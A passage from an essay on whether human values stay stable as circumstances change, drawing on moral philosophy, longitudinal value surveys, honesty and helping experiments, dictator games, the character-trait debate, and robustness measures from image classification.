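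It is also unclear how the wiser self should become wise. Reading the same books in a different order might lead a person to different values. Soares similarly expects people with identical values to diverge if they resolve inconsistencies differently. If people choose their own method of reflection, they may be torn about that too, or choose badly. If their wiser selves choose it, someone brainwashed by a manipulator into loving paperclips can endorse the brainwashing because he believes it showed him the truth. Extra checks don't remove the doubt either. Ten copies of a person could spend a thousand years thinking about each step, but there is no clear reason to use ten copies rather than a hundred.

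Carlsmith still finds imaginary wiser selves useful as advisers. Hardly any of them would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so people can be fairly confident that doing either would be a mistake. On harder questions, he thinks, people have to choose whom to trust. One reader added that people who are unsure of their values have the most to gain from deferring to a wiser self, but those with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for. The young Russian has firm convictions, at least about the land.

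### The peasants and the moral facts

The peasants would judge the landowner mainly by whether they got the land, and his account of his personal growth would not interest them much. They have no stake in his good opinion of himself, so they can conclude that he failed even when he thinks he succeeded. Dale and Saad argue similarly that an AI assistant that significantly affects only its owner may reasonably follow the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. The same distinction applies to people. If the landowner gives up wine, his own satisfaction with the change may be enough, but keeping the estate affects thousands of others.

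But the people affected can be wrong, and they can disagree. Freeing serfs also affects their owners, who may object. Some serfs may believe a priest who tells them that God gave them their place. Hens and future generations can't give a verdict. The people who do judge also have human values, so asking more of them doesn't provide a standard independent of those values.

Moral facts that held regardless of what anyone thought would provide such a standard. If they exist, human values generalize well when they lead people to the right answers. Everyone alive might be getting those answers wrong, and it would be hard to find out. Dale and Saad compare evolutionary debunking arguments to discovering that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Natural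 selection may have acted like the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct.

On the most ambitious version of the argument, people can't even guess what the right values are, because any principle they chose for correcting their values would be open to the same doubt. Dale and Saad think such versions are arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs. Narrower versions cast doubt only on particular values, such as the desire for retribution, so people can still use their other values to correct those. Some philosophers respond to the argument by concluding that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, but then we have to decide whose attitudes matter.

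### Progress and drift in the case of serfdom

Moral progress is change for the better, so a change can be both progress and value drift if the earlier person was wrong to reject it.

In 1800 most Russian nobles saw little wrong with owning serfs. Alexander II freed more than 23 million people in 1861, and hardly anyone defends serfdom today. A noble from 1800 might see our attitude as a collapse of respect for property and rank. We call the change progress, but our approval is weak evidence that it was. One of Byrnes's readers made a similar point about the ancient Egyptians, who would be dismayed that we don't worship the god Ra. We may think they would come to agree with us after enough reflection, but we would think so whether or not it was true.

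There is better evidence that the change was progress. Many serfs, who had the most at stake, rejected serfdom by fleeing or rebelling long before most nobles changed their minds. Nobles also defended serfdom with false claims of fact, for example that peasants were like children and couldn't manage their own lives.

Abolishing serfdom did not require every noble to have a change of heart, though. In 1856 Alexander told a group of nobles that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below, an appeal to fear. The state later made freed peasants pay for their land for decades. Powerful people may accept a reform because they have become kinder or because they are afraid, and if they accept it out of fear, we learn little about whether their kindness now extends further.

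Even real progress is weak evidence about what will happen next. Forethought rejects the argument that moral progress so far justifies optimism that people will come to share a motivation to promote what is good. One reason for caution is that people who list past improvements usually hold the values that prevailed.

### Three ways to check a change of values

In notes on the subject, Brewer asks how anyone could become confident enough to step into a machine that would change their values, and why a person might feel squeamish about a change they think will be good. A person might feel more confident if nobody had manipulated them, if their earlier and later selves both approved of the change, or if they would still approve of it after learning more.

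Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but Carlsmith thinks people understand the boundaries of manipulation poorly. Emotional rhetoric is one of the hard cases. Alexander II reportedly said that Ivan Turgenev's stories of peasant life had influenced his decision to free the serfs. Stories that move readers to pity could manipulate them or show them something they had ignored.

Whether a method could have convinced people of anything seems an imperfect test of whether to distrust it. The test would count against the speeches of a sufficiently gifted orator, but also against children's love for their families. Most children would have loved whatever family they grew up in, and that hardly makes their love suspect. The test also wouldn't count against persuasion that works only because of its content. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its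 readers into egoists. An altruist who considered the novel brainwashing might, after reading it, consider it a revelation.

Requiring approval from both selves rules out the disarmament campaigner's drug, because only the later self likes the result. It also rules out a noble's conversion to the serfs' cause if his younger self would have been appalled. And it permits some changes for the worse. If a young man joins a gang to become ruthless and is pleased when he succeeds, both his selves approve.

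The verdict can also depend on which two selves we compare. Parfit describes imaginary people who reproduce by dividing, like amoebae, so each begins life with her predecessor's memories and aims. Someone far enough down the line may share no distinctive memories, aims or traits with the first. Similarly, a woman might approve every birthday of how she changed over the past year, yet at sixty be someone she would have detested at twenty.

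More information can reverse many bad changes. A cult member may leave once she learns what the cult has hidden from her. But the middle-aged Russian may know exactly how poor the peasants are and still want to keep the land. It is also unclear what counts as information. If people try a machine that produces bliss and come to regard bliss as the highest good, they may have learned how good bliss is, or they may have become addicted. Learning more could even weaken a good value. Someone who reads about the evolutionary origins of kindness might start to care less about strangers.

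Here is how the three checks might apply to four changes:

| Change | Free of manipulation? | Both selves approve? | Survives more information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smoker who wants to quit loses the craving | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A student joins a cult and cuts off her parents | No | No | Probably not |
| A noble who has lived among serfs decides that they should be free | Yes | No | Probably |
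| A socialist who has inherited an estate decides to keep it | Yes | No | Quite possibly |

The noble and the socialist get almost the same results on the checks, although they have changed in opposite directions. They differ most obviously in what happens to the peasants, and none of the checks involves asking the peasants. Asking them would help distinguish the two men, but the peasants can answer honestly only if the landowner cannot punish them for it.

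## What studies of people have measured

Psychologists and economists have tested how well people's values hold up when circumstances change for about a century, though few have described their work that way. They have sent the same questionnaire to the same households for years, given schoolchildren a chance to cheat, and offered students money at a stranger's expense. Nearly all the changes in these studies are ordinary, such as growing older, moving abroad or running late. Each kind of study answers only some of the five questions.

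### The same questions for twelve years

Psychologists who track values over time mostly use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (care for everyone, and for nature) lie opposite power and achievement. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, and hedonism lies between stimulation and achievement. People rate how important each value is to them. Because some people rate everything as important, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their rating of each value. The resulting score shows how much someone cares about a value compared with their other values.

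Scores can be stable in two ways. Suppose three friends rate the importance of helping others, and rate it again ten years later:

| | Ada | Bill | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ten years later, if all three care less | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ten years later, if Ada and Cleo swap places | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's places in the two surveys. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place and 0 if the old places don't help predict the new ones. It is still 1 if all three friends come to care less but keep their places. If Ada and Cleo swap places, it falls even though the average stays the same, and anyone who chose Ada as a friend for her helpfulness now has a less helpful friend.

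Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Across nine of the values, the rank-order correlation between the first survey and the last averaged 0.44. It was already only 0.53 between the first two surveys, which were a year apart. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so much of the gap between these correlations and 1 probably comes from careless answers and from measuring a value with only a few items. If such errors alone explain the one-year figure, the underlying correlation over twelve years is about 0.83 (0.44/0.53). Some people's values must have changed in that first year, so 0.83 is probably a little too high.

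Average values changed most among Millennials, who were about 21 at the start. They came to care more about security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and less about stimulation and power. The rise in benevolence, which includes valuing friendship and helpfulness, was slight. Its rank-order correlation between 2008 and 2020 was only 0.25, so the Millennials who valued it most in 2020 were often not those who had valued it most in 2008. The sample included only 106 Millennials, so these figures are rough.

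Studies of other young people show a similar mixture. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years and found average rank-order correlations of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* covers 465 high-school students. Between the ages of 15 and 18, benevolence became relatively less important to them and dominating others became more important, whereas the Dutch Millennials moved the other way.

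It is less clear when values become stable. Leijen and colleagues found hardly any change in the oldest generation, but they analysed only people who had answered every survey, about a quarter of those who answered in 2008. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied 10,860 people from the same Dutch panel and found that change continues until late adulthood. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, studied two German panels over 18 and 26 years and found that all the values they measured kept changing up to the age of 40. In the larger panel, though, they had to measure attachment to tradition and security by how much people valued a happy partnership and having children. New parents may well value having children more without becoming more traditional in other ways.

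*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, reports small changes and moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing events. The panels show fairly well which values last and in whom, at least for adults in prosperous countries, and they compare people with their own earlier selves. It is less clear how much people's circumstances changed, because twelve years may include a divorce, a promotion or no major event. The panels also provide no standard for judging the result, since a lasting love of power counts as stability.

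### Police recruits, students and migrants

To find out how a particular change affects people's values, researchers have to follow people who all go through it. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed three such groups to find out whether people's values came to fit a new setting or had fitted it from the start.

| | People analysed | Time covered | Did their values fit at the start? | Did the fit then improve? |
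|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police trainees in England | 39 | 9 months | Yes | No |
| Psychology and business students | 131 and 65 | 2 years | Yes | Not overall |
| Polish migrants to Britain | 151 | 18 months | Mostly | Yes |

A study of 39 police recruits found that in their second week of training they already valued power and conformity more, and self-direction less, than other British people their age. Nine months later, after they had made arrests and worked alongside experienced officers, none of their values had changed significantly. This is mildly reassuring about people who gain some authority over others. But with so few recruits, the study could easily have missed a small change, and it measured power with only two questionnaire items, whose answers didn't agree very closely.

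The students had also chosen courses that fit their existing values. Bardi and colleagues surveyed applicants 8 to 11 months before their courses began and found that future psychology students already cared more about benevolence and less about power than future business students. The courses did little to widen this gap. Psychology students who were considering a lucrative career by their third year had come to care less about benevolence, but it was unclear whether considering such a career had changed their values or the change in values had led them to consider it.

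Only the migrants clearly moved towards their new setting, and Bardi and colleagues suggest that this is because so much of their lives changed at once. A police officer who values independence can still enjoy it at weekends, while a migrant has a new language, new friends and a new health service. Over 18 months, the overall difference between the migrants' values and British people's roughly halved on the researchers' measure. British people valued power less than people in Poland did, but the migrants arrived valuing it less than either group, so they moved closer to the British by coming to value it more. They matched the British on self-direction when they arrived, and then overshot. So they may have been adjusting to life as migrants more than absorbing British values.

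These results also make it hard to infer change from a single survey. Rudnev (2014), in *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants*, used such data to argue that migrants' values are very likely to change after they move. But the Poles who came to Britain already differed from other Poles within three months of arriving. If people tend to move to countries that suit them, a survey taken years later will show migrants who resemble their neighbours even if nobody's values have changed.

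All three groups chose their new lives. Changes that people don't choose may put more strain on their values, and *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* cites earlier reports of value change after serious illness, war and a military mission in Afghanistan. Like the police recruits, the official who applied for a post at the ministry chose her change. If her values hardly change there, one reason may be that she already had a minister's values when she worked at the permit office.

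### What a stable score leaves out

A person can give the same answers for twelve years and still behave quite differently by the end. The official might rate honesty as supremely important in both jobs while coming to think that honest people stand by their party. She might also come to care less about everything, and subtracting her average rating would hide the decline. A single term can also cover only part of a value. Leijen and colleagues had to measure power by how much people valued "social recognition", which someone who wants to control others but dislikes attention might not want at all.

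*The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* describes a weak or even nonexistent link between people's values and what they actually do, as opposed to what they report doing. Many researchers therefore rely on reports. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, for example, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people how often they did each of 209 everyday things. Such reports can show which activities go with which values, but someone who exaggerates their kindness when reporting their values may also exaggerate it when reporting their behaviour.

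### Giving children a chance to cheat

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tried to observe honesty directly. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. In one test, they collected the children's answers, secretly recorded them, and returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. Any answer that had improved overnight was a sign of cheating. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a high score meant they had peeped. In other tests, children could keep coins from a puzzle box or exaggerate how many chin-ups they had done.

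A child who cheated in one way often didn't cheat in another. The correlation between two different kinds of test was typically little more than 0.2, though it was much higher when the tests were nearly identical. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn to be honest in particular situations and have no general trait of honesty. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the data and found a modest general tendency toward honesty across the more reliable tests, so the original conclusion was somewhat too strong.

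These tests measure whether honesty carries over from one kind of temptation to another, with honesty judged by rules that the researchers and teachers took for granted. But a correlation compares children with one another, so it can mislead about how robust their honesty is. If every child in a class is honest on every test, the children don't differ and no correlation can emerge, although their honesty has generalized perfectly. A correlation of 1 can also come from a class in which half the children always cheat and half never do.

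### One act or fifty

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) used results like these to make a general criticism of the idea of traits. Mischel found that the correlation between a measure of someone's personality and what they did in a particular situation was rarely higher than about 0.3. Suppose half of a group scores high on an honesty scale, and half the group acts honestly in some test. A correlation of 0.3 then means that 65 per cent of the high scorers act honestly, compared with 35 per cent of the low scorers. That difference is useful to an insurance company, which makes predictions about many people, but a high score is weak grounds for trusting a particular person.

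Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single question is a poor exam. Suppose Dora is honest in 80 per cent of situations and Emil in 60 per cent. If a teacher tests each of them once, there is a 32 per cent chance that only Dora will be honest (0.8 × 0.4), a 12 per cent chance that only Emil will (0.2 × 0.6), and a 56 per cent chance that both will do the same, in which case the teacher learns nothing about who is more honest. With fifty independent tests each, there is about a 98 per cent chance that Dora will be honest more often than Emil.

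The same thing happens to correlations. If any two tests correlate at r, the average of k tests will correlate with the average of another k tests at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single tests correlate at 0.23, averages of nine tests correlate at 0.73, and averages of twenty-five at 0.88. Epstein found this pattern in students who recorded their feelings and actions every day. Records from one day predicted those from another poorly, but averages over a couple of weeks often agreed closely.

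Averaging works less well when the situations differ in kind. Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) observed how conscientious 63 college students were in settings such as lectures, homework and keeping their rooms tidy. When they averaged several occasions in the same setting, the correlation from one period to another rose from about 0.3 to 0.65. The correlation between different settings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. A student who was usually punctual for lectures would probably stay punctual, but might still keep a very untidy room. Mischel later argued that people are most consistent in how they respond to particular situations. For example, one child reliably lashes out when teased but not when scolded, and another does the reverse. Shard theory would predict roughly this.

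William Fleeson (2001) reconciled both sides' evidence. Several times a day for about two weeks, he asked students how they had been acting in the previous hour. A typical student was outgoing at some times and withdrawn at others, and varied over time about as much as people differ from one another. Yet each student's average was very stable from one week to the next. Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of behaviour with a stable centre and a wide spread.

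Whether values generalize depends on both a person's average behaviour and how much it varies across situations. Fifty tests can establish that Dora is more honest than Emil, even though she still cheats in one situation out of five. An employer who cares about her usual conduct over a year should look at her average, but someone about to trust her with one irreversible decision should look at her worst behaviour and whether the situation is likely to bring it out.

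### Seminarians in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson tested whether seminary students would stop to help someone in distress. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to discuss the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and the others were to discuss jobs for seminary graduates. The researchers told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that they should go straight over, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

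Sixty-three per cent of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who had to go straight over and 10 per cent of those who were late. The students' reasons for being religious did not predict who would offer help. Fifty-three per cent of those on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan offered help, compared with 29 per cent of the others, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance among 40 people.

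The groups were very small. Only one of ten late students helped, so the true rate for such students could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 45 per cent. It's also unclear what the late students had failed to value. Some seemed anxious when they arrived, as if they had noticed the man and felt torn. In a follow-up with other students, Batson and colleagues (1978) found that hurry reduced helping mainly among those who believed that the experimenter badly needed their help. So the late seminarians may have passed the stranger by to avoid letting down someone who was expecting them. Of the official's four possible failures, their concern for the stranger seems more likely to have been outweighed than absent.

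Situations and personality look similar in the size of their effects when measured on the same scale, although people sometimes describe situations as powerful and personality as weak. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted several famous situational effects into correlations and got about 0.4 for the effect of hurry on helping. A review by Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota (2003), covering a century of social psychology and more than 25,000 studies, put the average effect at 0.21. A standard that dismisses personality because a correlation of 0.3 is too low would also dismiss most situational effects.

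### Choosing not to know

In a dictator game, one person decides how to share money with another, who has no say. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber let the deciding player choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person, or $5 each. When everyone could see all the amounts, about three-quarters of the deciding players gave up a dollar and chose the equal split.

Other players could see only their own payments. The other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both people. Players could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half didn't. Among all the players who faced the original amounts, the share who chose equal payments fell to under 40 per cent. Kuang and colleagues inferred that much apparent fairness comes from people's wish not to seem selfish to others or to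 themselves.

The basic result has held up well, though the estimated effect has shrunk. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind design. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two-thirds of American players stayed ignorant, and selfish choices rose by about 21 percentage points when players didn't know each other's politics. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40 per cent avoided the information, and generous choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when everyone had it, less than half the drop in the original experiment. The effect isn't universal, as the title of *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* indicates.

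It is less clear why people don't click the button. A player who stays ignorant knows that the other person will get $1 or $5 with equal probability, or $3 on average, whichever option the player chooses. The only difference is then that the player gets a dollar more from the $6 option. So a player who skipped the button out of boredom would make the same choice as one who was looking for an excuse.

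tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, separated these motives by giving the same people several kinds of decision. When people divided money between themselves and a charity, the option of staying ignorant raised selfish choices by about 12 percentage points. But when they divided money between two charities, and had nothing to gain, ignorance shifted their choices by just as much, towards the option that gave more in total and away from the fairer one. Some people apparently dislike weighing one good thing against another, and others aren't paying attention.

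Because tho Pesch and colleagues observed each person more than once, they could also say how many people were consistent, which averages can't show:

| When all the amounts were visible | When people could stay ignorant | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Generous | 61% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 19% |
| Generous | Selfish | 17% |
| Selfish | Generous | 3% |

Most people stayed generous, and the drop came from about one person in six. A few of those may have switched for no particular reason, as the 3 per cent who switched the other way presumably did. Those who became less generous could still protect their opinion of themselves easily by not clicking a button, and more chances to avoid information this way would suit them. Byrnes's idea that people shut out suffering when facing it feels worse fits some of this behaviour, but it doesn't explain why anyone would avoid learning how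 much a second charity would get.

### Adding an option to take

John List (2007) changed the dictator game in another way. He gave both players $5 and the deciding player another $5, any part of which they could give to the other player. He then let other deciding players take money from their partners as well as give it.

| What the deciding player could do | Players who gave anything |
|---|---|
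| Give up to $5 | 71% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% |

When players could take up to $5, roughly four in ten took the full amount. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar reversal in Britain, and suggested that people in a standard dictator game give partly because the game offers them nothing else interesting to do.

If players simply cared a certain amount about the other person's money, the new option to take money should have made little difference to those who had been willing to give, because someone who would rather give a dollar than keep it has no obvious reason to prefer taking one. Many players seem instead to have compared the available options and picked one that wasn't the worst. Giving a dollar looks decent when the worst option is to give nothing, but a player who could have taken everything can give nothing and still look restrained.

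List also ran a version in which both players had to work for their money. About two-thirds of the deciding players then neither gave nor took, perhaps because they thought people should keep what they have earned. Christoph Engel's review of dictator games (2011) found that people give away 28 per cent of the money on average, and a later analysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann (2014) confirmed that an option to take reduces giving. People do give money away in these games, but the amount depends on the options they are offered, so the 28 per cent is not a general measure of how much they care about strangers.

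Of these experiments, List's most resembles the arrival of new technology, because it changed what people could do and left their incentives to be decent much as they were. It involved sums of a few dollars, as did the experiments in which researchers gave students power over one another's pay.

### Does anyone have a robust character?

Some philosophers have used this research to question whether people have general character traits. Aristotle and many later writers describe virtues as firm dispositions, so that a compassionate person helps in all sorts of circumstances and for the right reasons. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris argues that hardly anyone is like this, because small and morally irrelevant features of a situation make too much difference to what people do. He thinks people have narrower traits, so someone may be dependably honest when marking their own exam without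 being honest in general. Gilbert Harman (1999) goes further and suggests that there may be no character traits in the ordinary sense.

Doris emphasized a study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972), in which 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up some papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Later researchers repeated the experiment, some with larger samples, and couldn't reproduce anything like this effect, so it is weak evidence for a theory of character. The studies of hurried seminarians and of Hartshorne and May's children are better evidence.

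One reply is that a single act is a poor test of a disposition. Gopal Sreenivasan (2002) adds that the people being tested have to see the situation as the researchers do. A child who pockets a stray coin may not think of it as stealing, and in that case the act is little evidence of whether the child is honest by their own standards. Both points are reasons not to judge individuals hastily. We can't conclude that a particular seminarian who was running late and didn't stop to help lacked compassion, since even someone who helps nine times out of ten will sometimes walk past.

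The first point is a much weaker defence of a claim about most people. If late seminarians were typically disposed to help 90 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing only one helper in a group of ten would be about one in a hundred million. We can learn quite a lot about the average of many people from a single act by each, even though we learn little about any one of them. Defenders of character therefore need Sreenivasan's other point, that the late students may have thought someone was relying on them to hurry.

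Rachana Kamtekar (2004) offers another reply. She argues that virtue in the ancient sense involves thinking well about how to live one's life as a whole, which few people manage, so we shouldn't expect experiments on ordinary students to find much of it. Doris answers that an ideal hardly anyone can reach is a poor guide to conduct. He imagines a married person whose attractive colleague invites them to dinner while their spouse is away. Someone who trusts their character might accept, expecting to stay faithful, but someone who has read about the experiments would decline. Declining is good advice whichever side is right, and Aristotle might have given it too.

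Christian Miller (2013) takes a position between the two. He thinks most people have stable traits that are neither virtues nor vices, such as a readiness to help that increases with guilt and decreases with fear of embarrassment. His view fits the experiments better than either extreme, since most participants behaved decently under some conditions and badly under others, in ways researchers could often predict.

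The two sides in this dispute disagree less than they seem to. If virtue is real but rare, human values may generalize well in some people but not in most. Doris could largely accept this, because he denies that robust character is common and needn't deny that it exists. Defenders who appeal to rare virtue have in effect given up the claim that most people's values generalize well, at least if "well" means as reliably as Aristotle had in mind. Most people may still meet the lower standard of everyday decency.

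### Moving to the next town

Suppose the official turns down the ministry and moves to the permit office in the next town. These studies cover changes of about that size, so they give fairly definite grounds for predicting how she will behave. Her priorities will probably stay much the same, since police recruits kept theirs through a bigger change. If she has usually been fair to applicants, she will usually be fair to the new ones, because the work is of the same kind. Her record at the old office is weaker evidence of whether she will be fair to the colleagues who share her kitchen.

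She will also have lapses. The experiments suggest that on a Friday afternoon with a long queue, she may not notice that the old man at the window is confused, and that if she can approve an extension without opening the neighbour's objection, she might not open it. Either lapse could happen without any change in what she cares about. The town can cheaply make both less likely by hiring a second clerk and printing the objection on the first page.

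So most people's values stay quite stable through ordinary changes in their lives, and their usual conduct stays stable where the new situations resemble the old. Single acts are much less consistent. Even for ordinary changes, researchers have seldom measured both values and conduct in the same people before and after. Bardi and colleagues found that the Polish migrants came to care more about power during their first 18 months in Britain, but they didn't observe whether the migrants treated anyone differently.

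## What ordinary behaviour can tell us about untested conditions

Researchers could not ethically put the official in charge of a country to see what she would do. Anyone deciding whether to trust her with more than another town's permit office has to reason from what she and others have done in milder conditions. How much they can infer depends largely on how the evidence was collected.

### Clean records

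Suppose an auditor checks 300 of a person's decisions at random and finds nothing wrong. If the person's failure rate is constant and the decisions are independent, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 1 per cent. For n decisions with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n.

This limit applies to her average failure rate, and a low average can still include a disaster. If she gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, which is ten times better than the auditor can certify, she is still over 99 per cent likely to make at least one mistake in a career of 5,000 decisions. To have a 99 per cent chance of making none, she would need a failure rate of about two in a million. To establish that rate, the auditor would have to observe roughly 1.5 million decisions without a mistake, more than anyone makes in a lifetime.

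Reporting how many people misbehaved at least once can also make people look worse than they usually are. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) put people in groups of four for thirty rounds. In each round, players decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pot, and each token in the pot paid every member half a token. One randomly chosen player in each group had the power throughout to punish the others by reducing their earnings. Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when this player punished someone who had contributed more than the punisher. Over 80 per cent of punishers did so at least once. But if all punishers were alike and the rounds were independent, an abuse rate of just over 5 per cent a round would produce that figure. Hoeft and Mill describe the overall amount of abuse as high, and the rate per round is the better measure of that.

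Both calculations assume that future decisions will resemble the sampled ones. Suppose the official is fair except in the month before an election her party might lose, and the auditor's 300 decisions all come from years without such an election. Checking 3,000 decisions from those years would lower the limit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the limit still wouldn't apply to the month before such an election.

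Engineers have a similar problem with self-driving cars. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, note that a car should sometimes disregard a stop sign, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Cars trained on enormous amounts of ordinary driving data were still unreliable in such cases. The paper recommends testing for a system's breaking points, preferably with changes that cause large drops in performance. It also treats human performance as an insufficient standard, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly even groups of people handle rare events. The auditor would probably learn more from thirty decisions in which the applicant was a cousin or a party donor than from thousands of additional routine ones.

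Testers can only try the changes they think of, and they may miss the one that matters. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible disturbance "an ill-posed problem", because nobody has a formal description of them all.

### Doing better than expected

A person who behaves well after a change may have behaved better than most people all along. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a study of 204 programs that recognize objects in pictures. In their example, one program's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on a new set of pictures, and another's falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The second program is still slightly more accurate, but its accuracy has fallen much more.

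To separate robustness from general ability, Taori and colleagues compared how ordinary programs did on familiar and new pictures. On several tests the results lay close to a trend line, so a program's accuracy on familiar pictures predicted its accuracy on new ones. They define effective robustness as the amount by which a program beats this prediction:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is its accuracy on the familiar pictures, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy the trend line predicts. A program that does exactly as well as expected scores zero.

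We can apply this to people with invented numbers. Suppose a government moved several hundred officials from audited offices to unaudited ones and measured how often each acted fairly in both. Officials who acted fairly 95 per cent of the time under audit typically did so 85 per cent of the time without it, and those who started at 80 per cent typically fell to 60.

| | Fair under audit | Expected without audit | Actually fair without audit | Effective robustness |
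|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 95% | 85% | 83% | −2 points |
| Gina | 80% | 60% | 72% | +12 points |

The government should give the next unaudited post to Frank, who is still fair more often than Gina. Someone who wants to find out what keeps people fair without an auditor should study Gina. They should also test her again, because the highest scores among several hundred people will be partly due to luck.

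A change can improve effective robustness while making performance worse. Taori and colleagues found that programs trained to resist adversarial examples beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on a test that used small variations between video frames. Yet among programs with one common design, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the test than those without it. Similarly, an ethics course might shrink the gap between officials' audited and unaudited decisions by making the officials so nervous that they decide badly in both cases.

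Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2023) later criticized the usual way of calculating effective robustness, which measures ordinary performance on a single set of pictures. This is misleading when programs have learned from different data, because pictures that are familiar to one may be new to another. When Shi and colleagues accounted for several familiar sets, some programs that had seemed unusually robust lost much of their advantage. Gina might lose her advantage too if she had spent ten years in an office that nobody audited, because the new post wouldn't be much of a change for her.

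The analogy with people also fails in more basic ways. People had checked the labels on the new pictures, and in one of the main tests people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old, so a drop in a program's accuracy could be attributed to the program. A person's worse record in an unaudited post is harder to interpret, because the cases there may be harder and people disagree about which decisions are fair. People may also seek out the post or behave differently because someone is watching, which programs don't do. Among friends, nearly everyone may score close to 100 per cent, which leaves little variation from which to predict how they will behave elsewhere. Finally, the trend line has to come from people who have already been through the change, and nobody has ruled a country with the help of a superintelligence, so there is no way to calculate an expected score for that case.

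Taori and colleagues also found that programs' robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, at best weakly predicted their robustness to natural ones. Experiments with money are somewhat artificial too. A student who resists taking an extra $3 in a laboratory might be no more honest than average in public office, and researchers would have to follow the students into real jobs to find out.

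### Turning one dial at a time

Since a promotion changes several things at once, researchers have to vary them separately to find out which of them affects conduct.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, 24 per cent of leaders with one follower and 26 per cent of those with three made a selfish choice when they didn't have the greediest option. When they had it, the figures were 53 and 47 per cent. The extra option gave leaders more choice and also paid by far the most, so either the wider choice or just the money could explain the increase.

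The order of the changes matters too. In the second Swiss experiment, Bendahan and colleagues always gave leaders more followers first and the greediest option afterwards. Among leaders who received no extra power, the estimated chance of being greedy in every round of a stage was 14, 13 and then 15 per cent, so repetition alone doesn't explain why the others became greedier. But five rounds in charge of three people may have prepared leaders to take the greediest option once they had it. Randomizing the order would help to separate the effect of that option from the effect of having already led more people.

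Researchers also need to test combinations of conditions. Hoeft and Mill varied how much punishers could take from others and whether the whole group could see what each member had contributed. Making contributions visible reduced abuse substantially when punishers could wipe out the others' earnings, but not when their power was more limited. The other players could not retaliate in either case. Researchers would have missed this effect if they had tested only the weaker punishers.

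More discretion doesn't always lead to worse conduct. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, by Bandiera, Best and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 600 officials who buy supplies for the government of Punjab, in Pakistan. Shifting authority from monitors to these officials lowered prices by 9 per cent without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Monitors can also misuse their authority, and taking it away from those who do can improve results.

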